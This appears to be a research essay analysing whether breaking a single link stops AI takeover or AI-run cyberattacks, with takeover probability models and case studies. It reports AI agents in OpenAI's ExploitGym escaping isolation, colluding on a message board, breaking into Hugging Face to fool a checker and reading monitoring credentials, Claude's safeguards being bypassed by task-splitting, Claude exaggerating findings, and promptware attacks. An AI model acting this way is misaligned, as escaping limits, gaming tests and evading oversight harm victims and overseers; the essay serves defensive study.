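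This is a good argument that speed alone does not defeat staged defence. A barrier with no exploitable weakness works equally well at any speed, and the patch for the flaw WannaCry exploited was such a barrier. But the old worms were inflexible. WannaCry could not detect that its check was causing it to shut down, or look for another way into a patched computer. A person had to alter it, and did so badly. A capable AI might combine a worm's speed with a human intruder's ability to change plans, and we can learn little about that from the history of worms.

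Some of his evidence also quickly became outdated. He relies on the earlier of the two tests of Mythos Preview, and the model succeeded twice as often in the later one. He points out that nobody was defending the simulated network in the earlier test, and estimates that each success cost between $8,000 and $42,000. He adds that attackers may yet adopt AI on a large scale, and he doesn't expect purely reactive defences to cope if they do.

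The ordinary measures he recommends also have to be in place. He says defenders are losing to human attackers, mostly because companies neglect the basics. A well-run company can protect itself, but an AI seeking computers or money could still take them from companies that neglect these measures.

### Which side gets only one try?

People who discuss AI takeover disagree about whether the AI or humanity must succeed on the first attempt. On one view, the AI has to hide until it is ready, and a failed attempt would expose it and turn humans against it. On the other, humanity has to get things right on what Yudkowsky, in *AGI Ruin* (2022), called the "first critical try", because nobody will be able to try again after a failure.

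These views are compatible, since one concerns failed attempts and the other successful ones. A success ends the contest at once, but a failure ends it only if it leads to eviction. If every failure led to eviction, the AI would get one try, and V would equal s. If none did, humanity would have to win every time, like the intended victims of the Brighton bomb.

The two sides disagree more about how large s is. If s is 0.053, most attempts fail, and the outcome depends almost entirely on the response to failure. But if an AI waits until s is 0.95, its first attempt will probably succeed, so there would probably be no failure to respond to, even if the response were certain eviction.

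Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, ties the phrase "first critical try" to the moment when AI systems gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning roughly that they could disempower all humans if they tried. From then on, human safety depends on what the AI systems want, because limits on their abilities no longer protect people. He thinks people should try to keep any single AI from reaching that position by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. He expects it to be harder to keep a group of AIs from reaching it together, because people may need some powerful AIs to hold others in check.

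Carlsmith also points out that humans sometimes succeed at something difficult on the first try, as with the moon landing, by practising in similar conditions where mistakes do less harm. They might catch weaker AIs attempting to take over and learn from those attempts. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay quotes Paul Christiano, who expects to learn a lot about alignment from trial and error, and Sam Marks, who suggests that AIs may start deceiving people before they are good at it.

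Yudkowsky replies that he has never denied that people can learn from small failures, but he objects that the lessons may not carry over. The French had fought Germany before and could lose many soldiers without losing the war, but when their defences failed in 1940 they had no chance to rebuild them. Similarly, lending somebody ten dollars won't show whether he would steal a billion, because he can tell which sum is worth stealing. Yudkowsky argues that every experiment humanity is sure to survive involves an AI too weak to win, and that a sensible AI in that position has reason to behave.

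That last point is persuasive when applied to an AI that loses little by waiting. But an AI that expects its developer to replace it next month may prefer a poor chance of success to none, and some systems will misjudge their chances. Defenders could therefore see failed attempts first, though mostly by hasty or incompetent AIs. Another commenter said that nobody sensible disputes that we would learn something from such failures, and that the question is whether we would learn enough.

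Surviving the first critical try would not end the risk, since developers would presumably go on to build more powerful systems. One commenter notes that to keep takeover from becoming certain in the long run, the risk from each new system would have to fall faster than 1/n, where n is the number of systems so far. If the risks are independent and the nth system has a 0.053/n chance of taking over, a takeover is eventually certain, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. But the sum grows so slowly that the cumulative chance would reach one half only after about 250,000 systems.

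### Whether anyone acts on a caught attempt

The argument that a failed attempt would ruin the AI's chances assumes that people will respond well to it. Somebody has to recognise the attempt, believe it is real and act on it, as with a human intruder, but an AI's attempt may look like a malfunction, and a company that acts may lose its lead over its rivals. Other developers with similar systems have to act too, because otherwise the next attempt can come from one of theirs.

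So d also depends on a chain, and the defenders have to complete every stage of it. Suppose each stage has a 0.8 chance of going well. With a single developer, who has to recognise the attempt, believe it and act, d is 0.8^3, or 0.51, and an AI with s = 0.053 eventually succeeds about 10% of the time. If the attempt has to be recognised and believed, and then four developers have to act independently, d falls to 0.8^6, or 0.26, and the AI succeeds about 18% of the time. If the developers had agreed in advance to respond together, the AI's chance of success would fall back towards 10%.

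Competition could make the response worse than this, as it does in the race ending of AI 2027. A developer that withdraws its best model loses business while its rivals keep their customers, so it may call the incident a malfunction.

Computer security has a mixed record of responding to attacks. After WannaCry, researchers in several countries shared what they knew within hours, and Microsoft issued patches even for versions of Windows that it no longer supported. Yet some people still did not install the free patch, even though WannaCry was one of the most widely reported cyberattacks in history. Marcus Hutchins says that companies also often put off changing stolen passwords because doing so would disrupt whoever is using them. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay doubts that a failed AI takeover would lead to any lasting prevention of later ones.

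WannaCry is an imperfect guide to this, because few people who ignored it thought their lives were at stake. An AI caught trying to take over might frighten governments into acting much more firmly. But replacing an AI that runs a company or an army would be far more disruptive than changing a password, so there would also be stronger reasons to delay.

The time between attempts also matters. Carlsmith imagines one AI escaping and seizing resources in one country, and another doing the same elsewhere without any contact between them. If the second escape comes six months after the first, humans may already have recovered full control, but if it comes within days, they may have to deal with both at once. He adds that the first attempt could prompt others. AIs that had been waiting might join in because they expected it to succeed, or because they expected humans to be much more careful afterward.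 Defenders who catch one AI in the act should therefore check the others immediately, without waiting to finish working out what the first one did.

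## What recorded multi-stage attacks by AI systems show

Nobody has recorded an AI system trying to take over, but AI systems have carried out long attacks on computer networks, both for human spies and without anyone asking them to. Although these attacks had far smaller goals than a takeover, they can help test the claim that breaking one link is enough to stop an attack, because investigators can often establish which stages the attacker completed, what stopped it, whether it had another route, and whether it had already done harm.

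### A spying campaign in six phases

In mid-September 2025 the AI company Anthropic discovered that spies were using its model, Claude, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, which it calls GTG-1002, and divides the work into six phases:

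- Choosing targets: human operators picked about 30, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.
- Reconnaissance: Claude mapped each target's systems.
- Finding weaknesses: Claude looked for flaws and tested whether it could use them.
- Spreading: Claude collected passwords and used them to reach more of the network.
- Collecting data: Claude searched databases and sorted the contents by their value to spies.
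- Handover: Claude wrote up the results so that other people could continue the work.

Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of its targets and took data from at least some of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People decided when to move from studying a target to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its human operator for two to ten minutes.

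The attack could not continue without these human decisions, so they were links in the chain. But defenders could not use them, because people on the attacker's side made them. An AI acting for itself would not have to wait for anyone's approval.

The first barrier was Claude's training, which is meant to make it refuse such work. The operators got past it by dividing the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate on their own and misleading Claude about their purpose. Anthropic says the operators' sustained activity eventually led to their detection, which fits Bejtlich's view that intruders become easier to find as they spread.

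Anthropic then spent ten days investigating, banning accounts as it identified them and warning the organisations affected. The bans and warnings came too late for the organisations that had already lost data. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had passed its continuing access to other teams. Banning a Claude account does not close a backdoor in a victim's network, so only the victims could remove the intruders. The group could also have switched to another company's model, and most of its hacking tools were freely available open-source programs.

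It is less clear why the other intrusions failed, because Anthropic doesn't specify the phase at which they did. The cause could have been the targets' own defences, the bans or Claude's mistakes. Claude often exaggerated its findings. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it will protect people only while models remain unreliable.

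This account calls for caution because Anthropic was describing the misuse of its own product and could see only what the group did with Claude. It named no victims, did not explain how it arrived at 80 to 90%, and published no technical traces that other companies could look for in their own networks. It also stated as fact that the Chinese state sponsored the group, whereas MITRE lists the group in its catalogue only as likely connected with China.

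### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether AI agents can complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten runs, and later in six of ten. Researchers can repeat the test under the same conditions, so it is better evidence of how reliably an AI can finish a long chain than a single real attack is.

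A small improvement at each step can make a large difference to a chain this long. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, lowering the failure rate at each step from about 3.7% to 1.6% would double the share of runs a model completed, from 30% to 60%. A defender therefore can't rely much on the number of steps unless at least one of them is hard.

Anterola and colleagues consider the test the best public evidence of this kind of ability, but not a direct estimate of how often real attacks would succeed. One reason is that the designers give every attacker the same way in so that they can compare results, whereas a real attacker might deceive an employee or exploit a software flaw.

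The fixed entry makes the test easier because the agent doesn't have to find its own way in, but also harder because it has no alternative. As a result, the test can't show whether closing one way in would stop the agent, which is what a defender relying on a single barrier most needs to know.

The lack of active defenders in the earlier test matters more. Suppose defenders had a 5% chance of noticing each of the 32 steps and stopped the attack as soon as they noticed one. An agent would get through all 32 steps unnoticed 19% of the time, so a model that completed six runs in ten with nobody watching would complete about 12% of them. With a 2% chance of noticing each step, it would complete about 31%. A long chain gives even fairly inattentive defenders many chances to break it, if they stop the attack once they notice it. Between late May and early July 2026, OpenAI's staff noticed three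 times that its agents were getting around their restrictions, but did not stop them for good.

### The attack on Hugging Face

ExploitGym tests how well AI models can attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to break in. OpenAI ran the test with some of its usual safeguards switched off to measure what its models could do. It relied on isolation to keep the test safe. The agents had no direct access to the internet, and OpenAI did not intend them to communicate with one another.

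They did both through an internal server that supplied them with software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an investigation for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also sells.

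OpenAI set out the order of events in a technical report in August 2026:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in earlier experiments reach the internet through the package server. An OpenAI team notices disallowed internet access at around this time. |
| 27 June | An alert goes off. Staff trace it to ExploitGym and let the test continue. |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes the package server offline and starts to rebuild it. |
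| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts them out. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. |
| 19 July | After another alert, OpenAI begins to stop the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses this publicly. |
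| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved. |

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of those are probably impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, 93% were among these 198. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents worked out within hours how to produce the correct answers without breaking into anything. But they believed a checker would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how to fool this checker.

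OpenAI was not using such a checker, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks. They had wrongly concluded that their easiest route was closed, and so they looked for another. (OpenAI puts more emphasis on a search for ready-made solutions.)

### Whether one detection was enough

OpenAI noticed signs of trouble three times before the agents reached Hugging Face. Its response on 27 June was the weakest. Staff who investigated saw that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop.

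OpenAI took much stronger action on 5 July, when it found that agents had gained administrator control of the package server. It took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they had used and rebuilt the server. Staff had come across the agents' message board eight days earlier, but the leaders responsible for the response did not know about it or see why the messages mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed several warnings and failed to act on them, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

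Agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, and they soon began using a different flaw in the same server. OpenAI had blocked one way to complete this stage of the attack, but the agents could still complete it another way.

These events fit Bejtlich's cautious claim that one sign is enough to begin a response, but they contradict the stronger claim that a defender needs only one detection to win.

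Hugging Face had much less warning. Agents first ran their own commands on its computers at 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, the last at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, about 46 hours after that first command. By Schwartau's rule, Hugging Face would have had to detect the agents and respond within 13 hours, at a weekend, to keep them from gaining that access.

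Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's AI-assisted monitoring caught the intrusion, and that the company has since arranged for serious alerts to reach somebody within minutes on any day of the week. The company found no sign that the agents had altered the public models and datasets on its site, but the agents had already copied some internal data, four private collections of code and many credentials.

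Hugging Face's analysts first tried to study the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. The analysts then switched to a model they could run on their own computers. Defenders who depend on somebody else's AI may be unable to use it in an emergency.

Hugging Face shut out the intruder without knowing who it was, which shows that a victim can protect its own network without identifying the attacker. But this stopped the agents only at Hugging Face. They came from OpenAI, which kept running its tests for another six days. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a concerned customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

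On 19 July, agents in a new run found keys left by earlier agents and used them to regain control of the package server. An alert at 12:03 finally led OpenAI to end the tests, but staff didn't begin stopping them until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents went further into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They also solved one of their assigned tasks, three minutes before staff began to stop the tests.

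### Which single barrier would have been enough

The best candidate is a complete block on connections out of the test environment. The agents needed such a connection to reach Hugging Face by any route, even though they worked on many things at once and OpenAI warns other companies not to assume that such attacks "proceed linearly". OpenAI imposed this block on 20 July, first denying all outgoing access and then removing the package server from the environment. If it had done this on 5 July, the attack on Hugging Face would almost certainly not have happened.

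OpenAI had kept the package server because its agents needed software to do their work, so a block would have interfered with that work. Closing the server alone would not have been enough, because in May agents had also reached outside websites through a second service that gave some experiments limited access to the web. A block on outgoing connections would not have protected OpenAI's own systems either, since agents had taken over the package server from inside.

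Stopping the test for good on 27 June would have prevented this attack, but perhaps not a similar one. Agents in earlier training runs, unrelated to ExploitGym, had already learned to leave messages for one another and to look for ways onto the internet. OpenAI erased the first message board when it rebuilt the server, but on 8 July agents running the same research model found a new way to create one. To evict an attacker of this kind, a developer has to withdraw the model, as OpenAI eventually did.

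There was no obvious choke point on Hugging Face's side. On 11 July alone, agents found three separate weaknesses in the service that processes its users' datasets. Closing any one of them would have left the other two, though the three did not all give the agents the same degree of access.

In preliminary experiments after the attack, the safeguard instructions OpenAI normally gives its models made agents over a hundred times less likely to break into outside systems during ExploitGym. A hundredfold reduction might have left about seven attackers instead of 700. But a single agent found both the exposed Hugging Face credentials and the first way to extract secret data with them, and the others learned from its messages. A barrier that stops 99% of agents can still fail if the rest can use what one agent finds, although seven agents would have searched more slowly than 700.

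OpenAI also claims that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it reached this conclusion afterwards, when it knew what to look for. OpenAI already had alerts, and staff still let the test run on 27 June. A more important change may be its new rule that staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

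At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents suddenly stopped running, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators don't know why, but suspect that some outside process ended them. Losing the coordinators did not break the kill chain, as the remaining agents went on to copy a large private dataset later that day and Hugging Face's private source code early on 13 July.

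The message board may help explain this, because it preserved what each agent had learned. Agents sometimes handed their notes to a successor, and some risked failing their own tasks to test an idea for the others. The attackers could learn from their failures, much as the Lockheed Martin team learned from every attempt it blocked.

Over 90% of the 533 agents already using the board when the attack began soon joined in, although they recognised that doing so was outside their instructions. This weakens the hope that some AI systems will resist others, though nearly all of these agents were copies of the same model.

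Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI. The company set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential details from their report. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse most of it. They say they can't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI and Hugging Face kept separate records of the dates and the outcome, so those are much more reliable than the account of the agents' reasoning.

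### Assuming that the first stage will succeed

Bruce Schneier, who popularised attack trees, has also helped to develop a kill chain for attacks on AI assistants. In these attacks the attacker is a person, who hides instructions in something the assistant will read, such as an email or a web page. Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, call such instructions *promptware* and divide the attack into seven stages. They have examined dozens of attacks in this way, and describe two demonstrations by researchers:

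| Stage | Calendar invitation | Email |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access: the instructions enter the AI system | Yes | Yes |
| Privilege escalation: they get past the model's safety training | Yes | Yes |
| Reconnaissance: the model reveals what it has access to | No | No |
| Persistence: the instructions remain in stored data | Yes | Yes |
| Command and control: the attacker can send new instructions | No | No |
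| Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other programs or people | Yes | Yes |
| Actions on objective: the attacker gets what he wants | Live video of the user | Private data, sent to other people |

Schneier and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the first stage will succeed and to break the chain later. A language model receives its owner's commands and a stranger's email as one continuous text, with no firm boundary between them, and the researchers don't think current technology can fix this. For the later stages, they recommend limiting privilege escalation, constraining reconnaissance, preventing persistence, disrupting command and control, and restricting what the assistant may do.

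This advice is sensible, but the measures are not equally useful. Both demonstrations reached their goal without reconnaissance or command and control, so completely blocking either stage would not have stopped them. Schneier and colleagues also say that command and control is not strictly required. Every stage of a true kill chain is necessary, so this one has at most five links.

No attacker can skip the last stage, the harmful action itself. An assistant that can't start a video call can't film its user, whatever instructions it has read. But the defender has to block every harmful action the assistant could take, and each restriction makes the assistant less useful.

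The same reasoning could apply to AI takeover, which Schneier and colleagues do not discuss. Developers who can't be sure that training will give every system the aims they intended could assume that it will sometimes fail, and focus on what a system with the wrong aims could do.

### Where the attacks stopped

| Case | Stages completed | What stopped the attacker | Was another route open? | Did the stop come before harm? |
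|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | All six against some targets | Anthropic banned its accounts | Yes, through other models and existing access | Not for the organisations that lost data |
| 32-step test | All 32 in six of ten runs | Nothing in those six runs | No, the designers fixed the way in | The network was simulated |
| Hugging Face | Escape, break-in, spread and copying of data | Hugging Face shut it out, then OpenAI ended the tests | Yes, at several stages | No |
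| Promptware demonstrations | Five of seven | Nothing | Yes, two stages were unnecessary | Researchers staged the attacks |

In both attacks on real organisations, defenders stopped the attacker only after it had done some harm. They could recover because the harm was limited. Hugging Face could rebuild its machines and replace its credentials, and no other organisation had come to depend on the attacking agents. Defenders who responded equally late to an AI takeover would not be able to recover.

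We can't tell from these cases how often breaking one link is enough, because they are a selected sample. Anthropic published its account of GTG-1002 because the campaign was new and serious. A company has little reason to write a report each time its model refuses a spy's first request, so many of the defenders' easiest successes go unpublished. Attacks that nobody has noticed, which include the defenders' worst failures, are missing too.

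The record of these attacks also contains little evidence about how AI systems hide their actions from people. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked hard to deceive an automated checker, but OpenAI found little sign that they tried to deceive human reviewers. The agents still operated for weeks after staff first noticed them, and an AI attempting a takeover would have much more reason to hide.
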